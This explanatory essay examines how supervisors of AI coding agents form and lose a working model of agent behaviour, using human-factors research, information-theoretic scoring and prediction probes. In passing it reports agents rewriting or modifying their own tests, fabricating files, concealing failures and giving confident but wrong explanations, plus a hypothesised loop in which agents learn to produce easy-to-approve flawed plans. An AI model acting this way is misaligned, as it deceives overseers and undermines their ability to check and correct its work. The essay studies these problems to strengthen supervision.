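# Detecting when human supervisors lose a working model of an AI agent's behaviour

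## What it means to have a working model of an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database, without a person directing each step. Its supervisor is the person responsible for watching it, approving or refusing its actions, and intervening when they go wrong. This kind of supervision is much older than language models. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called it human supervisory control, described it for machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and divided the work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning includes forming an understanding of what the system can do, and learning includes revising that understanding based on what happened.

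A working model of an agent matters because a supervisor has to act before the consequences of the agent's behaviour occur. A supervisor who cannot anticipate what the agent will do can still watch the screen and approve actions, but has little basis for deciding when to intervene.

### What supervisors do

Most of the direct evidence comes from software development, where people already give long tasks to coding agents. They supervise these agents by approving individual steps, watching the run and reviewing the output, usually after putting some effort into the instructions.

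Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change before it went ahead (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and step-by-step approval is now one of several settings. Users who still approve each step judge it as part of a sequence that hasn't happened yet. Deleting a folder of compiled files, for example, is harmless if the agent is about to rebuild the folder and a nuisance if it isn't. The approval prompt shows the command, but the user has to work out what the agent will do next.

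Developers often watch an agent's run only intermittently. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects and then asked them to draw their workflow. The developers separated monitoring from a stage they called waiting, in which they planned another task or watched YouTube. One described reading the agent's output for a bit, going off to do something else, and stopping the run if things seemed "really off" on return. That judgement depends on having some expectation of the run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely followed a run in real time. Some noticed trouble when a run went on for an abnormally long time, which presupposes an idea of how long it should take.

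Review looks like the job that needs anticipation least, since the agent has already finished. But few reviewers check every line with equal care. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed first picks out the key areas that the agent has changed and goes to those, and a reviewer who knows where this agent tends to slip can choose such places better. Review also seems to be where much of the effort goes. When Park and colleagues coded 1,114 excerpts from developers' discussions on Reddit, 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. (That is a count of what people write about on a forum, which may differ from how they spend their day.)

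Developers anticipate an agent's behaviour even before it starts. They list forbidden actions and break tasks into small pieces. What they forbid depends on the failures they have met or can imagine, so a developer who has never imagined the agent deleting a file will not put deletion on the list.

### The working model, and what people confuse it with

A supervisor has a working model of an agent when they understand it well enough to anticipate what it will do in the situations that matter. This is a narrower version of cognitive psychology's "mental model", which Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe as a person's internal representation of a system, built up through interaction and shaped by prior knowledge and expectations. They complain, with some justification, that researchers use the term loosely, interchange it with related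 terms such as "folk theory", and study it by methods as different as interviews, free drawing and prediction tests. Defining a working model by anticipation makes the idea somewhat more precise, because a supervisor's predictions can be checked against what the agent does.

The definition requires less than a full mental model. A supervisor need not know how a neural network computes anything, just as a driver can predict a car's braking without understanding hydraulics. But the definition is still demanding, because the situations that matter may be rare. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that lists what version-control software should ignore. If the belief is wrong, the user may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. This user might predict nearly every edit and test run and still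 lack a working model of how the agent treats confidential data.

Having a working model of an agent is different from trusting it. Trust is a willingness to rely on the agent. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) defines calibrated trust, its desirable form, as reliance that fits the system's capability, its uncertainty and the context. A person can trust an agent without being able to say what it will do next. A developer who has learned that an agent rewrites failing tests to make them pass can predict that behaviour very well and still trust the agent very little. Even well-calibrated trust may rest only on a success rate. Knowing that nine in ten tasks turn out fine justifies moderate reliance, but it doesn't help a supervisor spot the one that fails.

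An agent's reliability is separate from how well its supervisor understands it. An agent that fails often can be easy to supervise if it always fails in the same recognisable way, while one that fails once in a thousand runs can be nearly impossible to supervise if its failures have no pattern. High reliability also makes the supervisor's understanding harder to assess, because someone who always expects the agent to do the right thing will nearly always be right.

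The third confusion is mistaking skill at the underlying task for a working model of the agent. It is probably the most tempting, since organisations tend to pick supervisors for their expertise. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh separate a person's task model (procedures, possible outcomes, equipment) from the team model, which covers the tendencies and roles of the other team members, including artificial ones. They point out that a domain expert may have a reliable task model and still misjudge what the AI can do. Their experiment comes close to isolating the difference. Participants managed a disaster-relief team and placed food and a generator on maps of a storm-struck city. One AI agent suggested a site for the food and another suggested a site for the generator. Both agents succeeded half the time in every condition. Only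 some participants received an explanation of how the two agents could process the same information inconsistently and how that affected the maps on display.

The participants with the explanation made better placements over time without slowing down, and judged the two agents' relative competence more accurately when the agents disagreed. So neither task difficulty nor the agents' success rate can explain the gain. The participants without the explanation were more vigilant, so close attention can be a sign that someone does not know what to expect. The agents in this experiment only suggested positions on an eight-by-eight grid, so it is unclear how far the result applies to agents that take long sequences of actions. The interviews with developers are at least consistent with it. Thirteen of the 17 had programmed for seven years or more, yet several felt they had little control over how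 their agents worked, and one was unsure what reasoning the agents used.

### Situation awareness and projection

A supervisor who has lost track of a run can make only limited use of a mental model of the agent. Human-factors researchers have a separate term for keeping track, situation awareness, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. For example, a coding agent's supervisor might perceive that the agent has opened the database settings, comprehend that it is looking for the cause of a failed connection, and project that it will next try to change the password.

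To project what an agent will do next, a supervisor needs both a working model, which is standing knowledge of how the agent behaves, and situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening in the current run. A supervisor who knows the agent well but has spent twenty minutes on another task must catch up on the run before they can project. Reading every line of the log may take a supervisor who doesn't know the agent only as far as the second level of situation awareness, comprehension.

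The theory comes mainly from aviation and similar fields. Midwood extends it to pilots working with autonomous systems, saying that the pilot has to understand the system's capabilities, limits, current mode, intended actions and confidence. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise treats awareness of a system's current and projected performance as critical for overseeing AI systems in general. It also warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate mental model of a system that learns and changes. Such changes are one of several reasons a working model goes out of date.

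### Putting the gap into numbers

Probabilities can express how strongly a supervisor expects each action. Suppose that after finishing a change, a coding agent runs the tests 70% of the time, edits another file 20% of the time, and deletes a file 10% of the time. An informed supervisor knows these figures, while a mistaken one thinks the agent runs the tests 20% of the time and edits another file 70% of the time.

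Claude Shannon's information theory, founded in 1948, gives a way to measure a supervisor's surprise in bits. Surprise is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the supervisor gave to what the agent then did. If the supervisor gave the action a probability of one half, the surprise is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and if the supervisor was certain of the action it is zero.

| Next action | Agent's probability | Informed supervisor's forecast | Surprise (bits) | Mistaken supervisor's forecast | Surprise (bits) |
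|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.515 | 0.2 | 2.322 |
| Edits another file | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| Deletes a file | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.1 | 3.322 |
| Average over many occasions | | | 1.16 | | 2.06 |

The averages weight each surprise by how often the agent takes the action. For the informed supervisor the average is the entropy of the agent's behaviour, the least average surprise that anyone with the same information can achieve:

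H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.16 bits

Here p(x) is the agent's real probability of taking action x, and the sum runs over all the actions. For the mistaken supervisor the average is the cross-entropy, which combines the agent's real probabilities with the supervisor's forecasts q(x):

H(P, Q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = 0.7 × 2.322 + 0.2 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 2.06 bits

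The difference of 0.90 bits, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the error in the supervisor's model. The remaining 1.16 bits come from the agent's own variability and should not be counted against the supervisor. A third person who knew nothing about the agent and gave each of the three actions an equal chance would average 1.58 bits, which is better than the mistaken supervisor's average. A person with a confident but wrong model can therefore predict the agent's behaviour less well than someone who knows nothing about it and assumes nothing.

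Average surprise does not account for harm, which is a serious limitation for supervision. Someone who assigns probabilities of 0.75 to the tests, 0.24 to the edit and 0.01 to the deletion has an average surprise of 1.37 bits, only 0.21 above the minimum, even though they have nearly ruled out the one action that might destroy work. They may well lack a working model by the definition above, but a score averaged over all actions would hardly show it.

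The agent's variability also depends on what the supervisor can see. Imagine that half of all changes touch a single file, and that after those the agent always runs the tests. After changes to several files it runs the tests with probability 0.4, edits another file with probability 0.4 and deletes a file with probability 0.2. Averaged together, the two cases give the original 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But a supervisor who knows these habits and checks how many files the change touched has no surprise in the first case and 1.52 bits in the second, for an average of 0.76. Looking at the file count has removed 0.40 bits of uncertainty. That reduction is the mutual information between the file count Y and the next action X:

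I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = 1.16 − 0.76 = 0.40 bits

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the file count is known. The same formula applies to a supervisor's forecasts. The informed supervisor gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 every time, so the forecasts match the long-run frequencies exactly but have no mutual information with the agent's individual actions. Mutual information has to be read together with cross-entropy, which is sensitive to whether the forecasts favour the right actions. A supervisor whose forecasts change with the file count, but who attaches the wrong action to each case, still scores 0.40 bits of mutual information because the forecasts vary in step with the actions.

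These calculations use invented figures. With a real agent, nobody knows the true probabilities, and a supervisor's forecasts are available only if someone asks for them before the agent acts.

### Supervision in name

A supervisor who can anticipate an agent's actions may still have no effect on them. Supervision is nominal when it exists formally but outcomes would be the same if a script approved every action. A high approval rate does not by itself show that supervision is nominal. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but their supervision would still be effective if the 3% they refused included the dangerous commands.

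*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative scenario in which a system keeps reallocating tasks as the status of units changes. The number of items each officer has to review depends on how fast the system produces them, and approval becomes routine. Richard, Frase and colleagues argue that once officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They write that supervisors need a usable mental model of the system's state, likely next actions and limits, along with awareness of the situation. Supervisors also need the authority and time to intervene before harm unfolds.

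A supervisor may be able to predict what an agent will do but not intervene, or the reverse. An engineer may see exactly what an agent is about to do to a production database but have no permission to stop it. Or the engineer may have permission but an intervention window of only two seconds, which is the time between the first sign that an action is wrong and the point where nobody can stop or undo it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues faced less dramatic limits, working with an agent that another team had set up and having no say in which model it ran on. The developer also found that redirecting an agent mid-run did not get it back on track, and that the only remedy was to stop and start again.

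The opposite case is a supervisor with a stop button, full permissions and plenty of time, who would have given the deletion of a file a one in a hundred chance. Training might help this supervisor, but it would not help the engineer without permissions, who could reach the 1.16-bit minimum in forecasting and still be unable to save the database.

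## How a supervisor's model stops matching the agent

The supervisor who would have put the chance of the agent deleting a file at one in a hundred may once have predicted its behaviour more accurately. A working model goes out of date because the supervisor stops learning about the agent, because the agent changes, or both. Much of the evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms. Newer studies of AI agents mostly describe what supervisors do and say, and rarely measure what they know about the agent.

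### Watching instead of doing

People who monitor an automated system tend to cope worse when it fails than people who have been doing the work themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much control the operator kept and looked at what happened when the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness operators lost depended heavily on their level of control.

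The operators might have grown complacent and stopped paying attention, or automation might have changed the feedback they received. Endsley and Kiris thought the operators had most likely gone from processing information actively to receiving it passively. If so, telling a supervisor to concentrate harder would probably not be enough.

Passive monitoring plausibly damages the supervisor's working model of the agent as well as their situation awareness. Supervisors who only approve what appears on the screen can do so without forming an expectation first, as they would have to if they made each decision themselves. When they skip that step, they have no expectation to compare with the outcome, so errors in their model go uncorrected.

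Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the longer-term version of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with what she called an "arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to monitor the system and, if something goes wrong, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this passage to people who check the output of language models. Bainbridge's irony is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator, who has had less practice.

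The evidence on coding agents so far mostly concerns how well developers understand the code. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes coding agents with adjustable autonomy, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase, and 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. Their advantage largely disappeared when they later had to extend the work without the agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" changing a font size because the agent had written the code.

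None of this measures whether these people could still anticipate the agent, but a supervisor who no longer knows the code will struggle to guess which file the agent will turn to next, however well they know its habits.

This kind of loss shows up as delay. Richard and colleagues, summarising the human-factors research, write that operators who monitor a system detect failures later and need time to reconstruct its state before they can intervene. An agent's supervisor might have to scroll back through the log before answering a simple question about the current step.

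### Exceptions that rarely come up

Even an attentive supervisor can lose track of an agent's unusual behaviour. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, proposed a mechanism for this, using the Boeing 737's autopilot as the case. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had found that highly qualified pilots had obvious gaps in their understanding of cockpit automation. Javaux wrote out 44 rules that determine when four of the autopilot's modes become ready, switch on or switch off. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so he also had to consult instructors, a maintenance engineer and a simulator.

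According to Javaux, what pilots remember depends on how often they meet each case. If a rule seldom comes into play, they remember it weakly. If a rule is in constant use but one of its conditions is almost always true, they remember the rule and drop that condition. Javaux calls this frequential simplification.

For example, pressing the altitude-hold switch makes an aircraft hold its current altitude, unless the autopilot is already following the glide slope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times a flight, but rarely while the glide slope is engaged, so they come to remember only that pressing it works. When the glide slope is engaged, they press the switch repeatedly and nothing happens.

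A more dangerous example is the go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. The autopilot levels the aircraft off at the target altitude only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, has a suitable setting. Go-arounds are rare, and both conditions usually hold. Several other modes level off without these conditions, and pilots apply that simpler rule to go-arounds too, which Javaux calls inferential simplification. A pilot who does this may not check that the aircraft has levelled off, and it may climb through the target altitude.

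Something similar could easily happen with an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent changes a production database in one session out of 20. It asks for confirmation first, except in one out of 20 of those sessions, when a setting left over from an earlier task turns the question off. The exception then occurs once in 400 sessions. After 400 sessions, a supervisor still has a 37% chance of never having seen it:

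(1 − 1/400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Meanwhile, after roughly 19 confirmations, the supervisor has come to expect the agent always to ask. A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described relying on a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right "almost all the time". Supervisors who rely on such familiarity should predict the agent's common behaviour well but its exceptions poorly.

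Javaux called his results preliminary. He estimated the frequencies by interviewing instructors, some of whom rarely flew ordinary flights. Instructors at the same airline also confirmed his predictions, so the confirmation was not very independent. He later attributed the pattern to implicit learning, which people do without setting out to learn anything (*A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, 2002). The autopilot follows fixed rules, whereas an agent may act differently in two situations that look identical. That would give its supervisor even less to learn from, but this is an extrapolation. As in the cockpit, the sign to look for is probably a supervisor who repeats a command that usually works and can't say why it has stopped working.

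### When the agent changes

A supervisor can also learn an agent's exceptions correctly, only for those exceptions to change later. The classic experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, predates today's agents and used a simpler system, a classifier that gave people advice. People who work with such a system learn roughly where it goes wrong, which the researchers call its error boundary. At the 75th of 150 rounds, they replaced the classifier, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. For some participants the update was compatible with the old error boundary, and for others it introduced new errors.

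Compatible updates improved the joint performance of person and classifier, while incompatible ones made it worse even though the classifier had become more accurate. An example with invented figures shows how. The old system gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right. Its user has learned to recognise the other 200 and does them personally, getting 90% right. The new system gets 850 right, and the user at first divides the work as before.

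| | System alone | Left to the system | Done by the user | Person and system together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 800 right | 800 of 800 right | 180 of 200 right | 980 right |
| Update with no new errors | 850 right | 800 of 800 right | 180 of 200 right | 980 right |
| Update with 100 new errors | 850 right | 700 of 800 right | 180 of 200 right | 880 right |

In the last row, 100 of the system's 150 errors are on tasks the user has learned not to check. The user's knowledge of the old system is now harmful because it leads them to check the wrong tasks.

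Bansal and colleagues found that training a classifier on more data could produce surprisingly incompatible updates. They proposed a training objective that penalises a new version more heavily for errors the old one didn't make, but found that using it requires developers to trade some accuracy for compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users to try to improve this trade-off. Both methods depend on comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks, which is harder when the system takes long sequences of actions.

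A supervisor's understanding of an agent is even harder to keep accurate when the agent changes without a new version. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can change through its prompts, tools, memory and runtime policies while the underlying model stays the same. In their imagined example, a military system passes its picture of the situation from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences from earlier observations. The relieving officer cannot tell the inferences from the observations. Because the records list the system as unchanged, nothing prompts anyone to test it again or, presumably, prompts the officer to reconsider how it behaves.

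An agent's behaviour can shift within a single run. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes or an hour the agent "starts doing random things". Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the project. A developer in Park and colleagues' study called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". The estimate of 30 minutes or an hour dates from the summer of 2025 and may well be out of date for newer agents.

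If an announced update changes how an agent behaves, the agent will probably surprise its supervisor several times soon after the release. Surprises caused by memory or a new tool have no obvious starting date, so the supervisor may dismiss each one as a fluke.

### Reading the plan instead of the run

Many coding agents write a plan before they start and a summary when they finish. Both are much shorter than the record of what the agent did, and supervisors under time pressure read them first. Dhanorkar and colleagues, citing five of their 17 interviewees, found that developers treated the plan as a faithful proxy for the agent's work and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between."

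There are sensible reasons for this. Another of the five found that following and criticising every step was "not scalable" for someone who has to move fast. This developer instead settled the product requirements first, then the technical specification, the interface and the implementation plan, ending with tasks that the model could "blindly follow". A developer who has worked through a plan in this detail knows a good deal about what the agent is supposed to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues call such habits necessary adaptations rather than lazy shortcuts.

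A supervisor can reliably predict an agent's actions from its plan only if the agent follows the plan, and even a small chance of departing from it at each step adds up. If an agent follows each step with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it completes a ten-step plan exactly as written only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Some departures will be improvements, such as working around a missing library, but a supervisor who reads only the plan won't learn of any departures, good or bad. Over time, the supervisor may become very good at predicting the agent's plans without getting any better at predicting its actions.

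An agent's summaries and explanations can also mislead supervisors. One developer estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, while sounding as confident as usual. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones, or fabricating files. Test results are a more independent check, and developers in the interviews also relied on them, but *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that coding agents may modify their own tests.

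It is unclear how often plans mislead supervisors. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers about their habits but did not compare plans with logs. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one company, and most delegated fairly small tasks, in which an agent has less opportunity to depart from its plan. When asked what the agent did, a supervisor who has been misled by a plan will describe what the agent planned to do, which is easy enough to check.

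### When approvals train the agent

The supervisor's decisions may also change the agent. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and companies often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop. An alert supervisor scrutinises a plan and sometimes refuses it, whereas a tired one approves it quickly if the explanation reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence of quality.

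Training an agent on reviewers' approvals can favour flawed plans even if nobody intends it. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of careful but tedious plans and send the rest back for being too long. If they catch only 5% of the flawed plans that are short and confident, they approve the other 95%, and training would favour the flawed plans. If they caught half of the flawed plans, they would approve only 50% of them, and training would favour the careful plans.

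Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their position paper does not measure it. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that a developer trains on supervisors' approvals and that its agents' plans became easier to approve without becoming better. The closest evidence they cite is that users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily over less agreeable ones. They also mention a shift towards training on feedback from AI systems, which they see as weakening human correction. That shift should also weaken this loop, at least where supervisors' approvals count for less in training.

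If the loop exists, it would be especially hard to notice. After an incompatible update, the supervisor at least runs into surprises. An agent trained to win approval would show the supervisor fewer things that look surprising, while its behaviour moved into areas that supervisors seldom inspect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. A change in style alone would be weak evidence of the loop, since clearer plans can also be better ones, and the supervisor's approvals can't be used to tell whether they are.

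### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, much as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On that view, designing around today's difficulties would address only a temporary problem.

They reply that authorising an agent's actions, unlike evaluating a search engine's results, requires the user to keep track of a long plan as it unfolds. They point to growing reports of difficulty staying attentive, and to brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people using language models. They also doubt that there is enough time to adapt, because agents' capabilities are growing faster than cognitive science can follow and some improvements make failures worse.

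The point about time is the most persuasive. Supervising an agent may be harder than judging search results but still learnable. The brain recordings come from people writing essays, and reports of early difficulty are to be expected even if people improve with practice. But people may not be able to relearn an agent as fast as it changes. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, performance dropped after the update and then stabilised, so people do recover from a change, but those participants faced only one update. If relearning an agent takes two weeks and the agent changes every four weeks, its supervisor works with an outdated model half the time.

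In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) answer an older form of the objection, which they trace to Socrates' warning, reported by Plato, that writing would make people forgetful. They argue that writing and calculators each took over one limited function, whereas AI systems can take over judgement. Companies also have commercial reasons to encourage heavy use, and personalised systems adapt to their users, which calculators do not. This adaptation matters most for a supervisor's working model, because calculators stayed the same while people learned to use them.

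Margondai and colleagues admit that the evidence for lasting harm is "convergent rather than conclusive". One of the stronger findings they cite comes from an observational study at several medical centres, in which colonoscopists detected fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in unaided procedures after several months of routine AI assistance. This is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but the study does not show whether the doctors had become worse at anticipating the AI system's mistakes. Margondai and colleagues also accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that an emergency may not leave time for relearning.

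People may also adapt in ways that don't help. Developers already rely on the plan when there is more work than they can follow, and this saves them time whether or not it keeps them informed.

A study could settle much of this by following the same supervisors for several months. One group would work with an agent that stays fixed and the other with an agent that receives ordinary updates, and both groups would regularly predict their agent's actions before seeing them. If people adapt as they did to search engines, prediction errors should fall in both groups, for rare actions as well as common ones, and any rise after an update should be brief. If Javaux's account carries over, even supervisors of the fixed agent would get better at predicting its common actions but stay poor at predicting the exceptions. If only the group with the fixed agent improved, the pace of updates would probably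 be the cause, and less frequent or better-explained changes might help more than further training for supervisors.

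## Asking supervisors what the agent will do next

In a prediction probe, the supervisor predicts the agent's next action before seeing it. This is the most direct test of a working model, because it measures the ability to anticipate the agent's behaviour, which the definition requires, and because hindsight cannot influence the answer. But most of the evidence about such tests so far comes from tasks simpler than supervising an agent, such as predicting how an algorithm ranks posts or how a language model answers yes-or-no questions.

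### Running the test

Suppose one of a coding agent's tests has just failed. The agent might correct the code, rewrite the test so that it passes, ask the supervisor, or do something else. The software that tests the supervisor pauses the display and hides the next action. The supervisor, who can see everything up to that moment, gives each option a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. The software then reveals the action and scores the answer.

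Before the run starts, the tester should decide how to choose decision points. Anyone who picks them afterwards will be tempted to choose moments when the agent did something odd, which almost any supervisor would predict badly. One reasonable rule is to take a random sample of ordinary steps, plus every step at which the agent could do something hard to undo, and to report the two groups separately. The list of options should be the same at every decision point of a given kind. If "delete the backup" appears only when the agent is about to delete the backup, supervisors can work out the answer from the list.

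Testers can run probes live or on recorded runs. With a recording, ten supervisors can answer the same questions without delaying anyone's work, but most of them didn't write the agent's instructions and may know less about the task than they would about their own. Live probes test supervisors on their own tasks, but supervisors learn something each time the software reveals an action, so those who answer probes every day may come to understand the agent better than colleagues who don't.

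### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of decision points at which the supervisor's most likely option was right. This ignores how confident the supervisor was. The logarithmic score is the surprise in bits, −log₂ q(x), with q(x) again the supervisor's forecast. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, adds up squared errors over all the options:

Brier = Σ (q(x) − o(x))²

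Here o(x) is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, for a supervisor who was certain and right, to 2, for one who was certain and wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Cautious supervisor | Confident supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the code | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Rewrites the test | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Asks the supervisor | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.02 |
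| **If the agent corrects the code:** surprise (bits) | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| **If the agent rewrites the test:** surprise (bits) | 2.32 | 6.64 |
| Brier score | 1.03 | 1.87 |

Both supervisors think the agent will most likely correct the code, so counting right answers would give them the same score. Both finer scores distinguish between them. Those scores also encourage honesty, since supervisors do best on average by reporting the probabilities they really believe.

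The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If the confident supervisor had given the rewritten test a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the logarithmic score would rise from 6.64 to 9.97 bits, while the Brier score would barely change. The logarithmic score is therefore better at identifying a supervisor who has almost ruled out a dangerous action. However, its average becomes infinite if a supervisor even once gives a 0% chance to something the agent then does. To prevent this, testers can set a minimum of, say, 1% on every option, and they can report both scores.

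Neither score accounts for harm. Multiplying the score by ten whenever the agent does something destructive, to account for it, would give supervisors a reason to overstate the chance of destructive actions. Under the logarithmic score, a supervisor who thought deletion had a 5% chance would then do best by reporting about 34%. Asking more often at points where the agent could do damage, and scoring those answers in the usual way, avoids this problem.

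A few probes give only a rough estimate of how well a supervisor can predict the agent. If a supervisor predicts correctly at 70% of 50 decision points, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The margin is wider if many of the points come from one run, because a supervisor who has misread that run may get them all wrong for the same reason.

### What to compare the score with

If a supervisor correctly predicts the agent's next action at 78% of decision points (another invented figure), that score means little until the tester knows what someone without a working model would have scored and what the best possible score was.

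| Predictor | Right |
|---|---|
| Always guesses the agent's commonest action | 74% |
| Skilled newcomer who reads the same log | 77% |
| The supervisor | 78% |
| Best possible, estimated from repeated runs | 90% |

Someone who always guessed the commonest action would have been right 74% of the time, so the supervisor's 78% is less impressive than it sounds. The newcomer should be as good at programming as the supervisor but have no experience of this agent. Their 77% shows how far programming skill and the log can take a person. The supervisor's experience of the agent has added one percentage point, and there are 12 more to gain. (A real difference of one point would take thousands of probes to establish, unless both people answered the same ones.)

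To estimate the best possible score, the tester saves the agent's state at each decision point, runs the agent from there perhaps 20 times, and counts how often it takes each action. If it takes the same action 18 times out of 20, nobody can expect to do much better than 90% at that point. Twenty runs make the agent look slightly more predictable than it is. With four options, the usual estimate of its entropy is roughly 0.1 bits too low. A larger difficulty is that the tester has to restore the files, the conversation and any outside services to their earlier state, which is hard if the agent has already emailed a customer. The supervisor may also be unable to see everything in the saved state, in which case the interface accounts for part of the gap between the supervisor's score and the best possible score.

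A supervisor's predictions can also be compared with those of software. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many short programs that might explain an agent's past actions, then gave more weight to those that fitted best. They tested the method on scripted agents in a grid world and on language-model agents in a simulated household, where it predicted which high-level tool the agent would use next. It beat rival methods by as much as 50%, and it predicted human players' moves in the grid world about as accurately as people did. If a program like this predicts an agent much better than its supervisor does from the same log, the agent has regular habits that the supervisor has missed. If the program does no better than guessing the most common action, the agent may be erratic or the program may be poor.

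### Good predictions from a wrong model

A supervisor can also score above all these comparisons for the wrong reasons. The clearest evidence comes from *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed of political posts in ranked order, without being told anything about the ranking rule. They then practised choosing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. In the final round they made the same kind of choice without feedback. Guessing would have been right half the time.

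Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if the idea behind it came readily to mind, the idea formed a single concept, and the algorithm applied that concept much as a person would. Participants were right 85% of the time on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time on the rest. Computational complexity mattered much less. For example, people could predict a language model's ranking of posts by how factual they sounded, but not a ranking by the proportion of punctuation marks that were commas.

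Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed, and two researchers rated how closely each description matched the real one. Only 133 people, or 11%, had a highly or completely matching model. Complete matches went with 97.5% accuracy and high matches with 90%, so people who had found the rule rarely had trouble applying it. Of the 133, 125 were working with algorithms that met all three conditions. (The paper gives this as 61% of the people in those conditions, but five algorithms with about 50 people each would make it closer to half.)

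Yet 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. They had found cues that happened to correlate with the real rule. In the study's pairs of posts, ranking by likes gave the same order as ranking by replies, retweets or views, so participants who thought the algorithm used any one of these predicted nearly every ranking correctly. One participant scored 87% by ranking the shorter post higher, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

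A cue like this is dangerous for supervisors of agents because it can stop working without warning. In the earlier database example, the supervisor believes the agent always asks for confirmation, but it asks only because of a setting. While that setting stays on, the false belief and the true one lead to the same predictions, so ordinary probes can't show which one the supervisor holds. The tester has to find or create a case where the two beliefs lead to different predictions.

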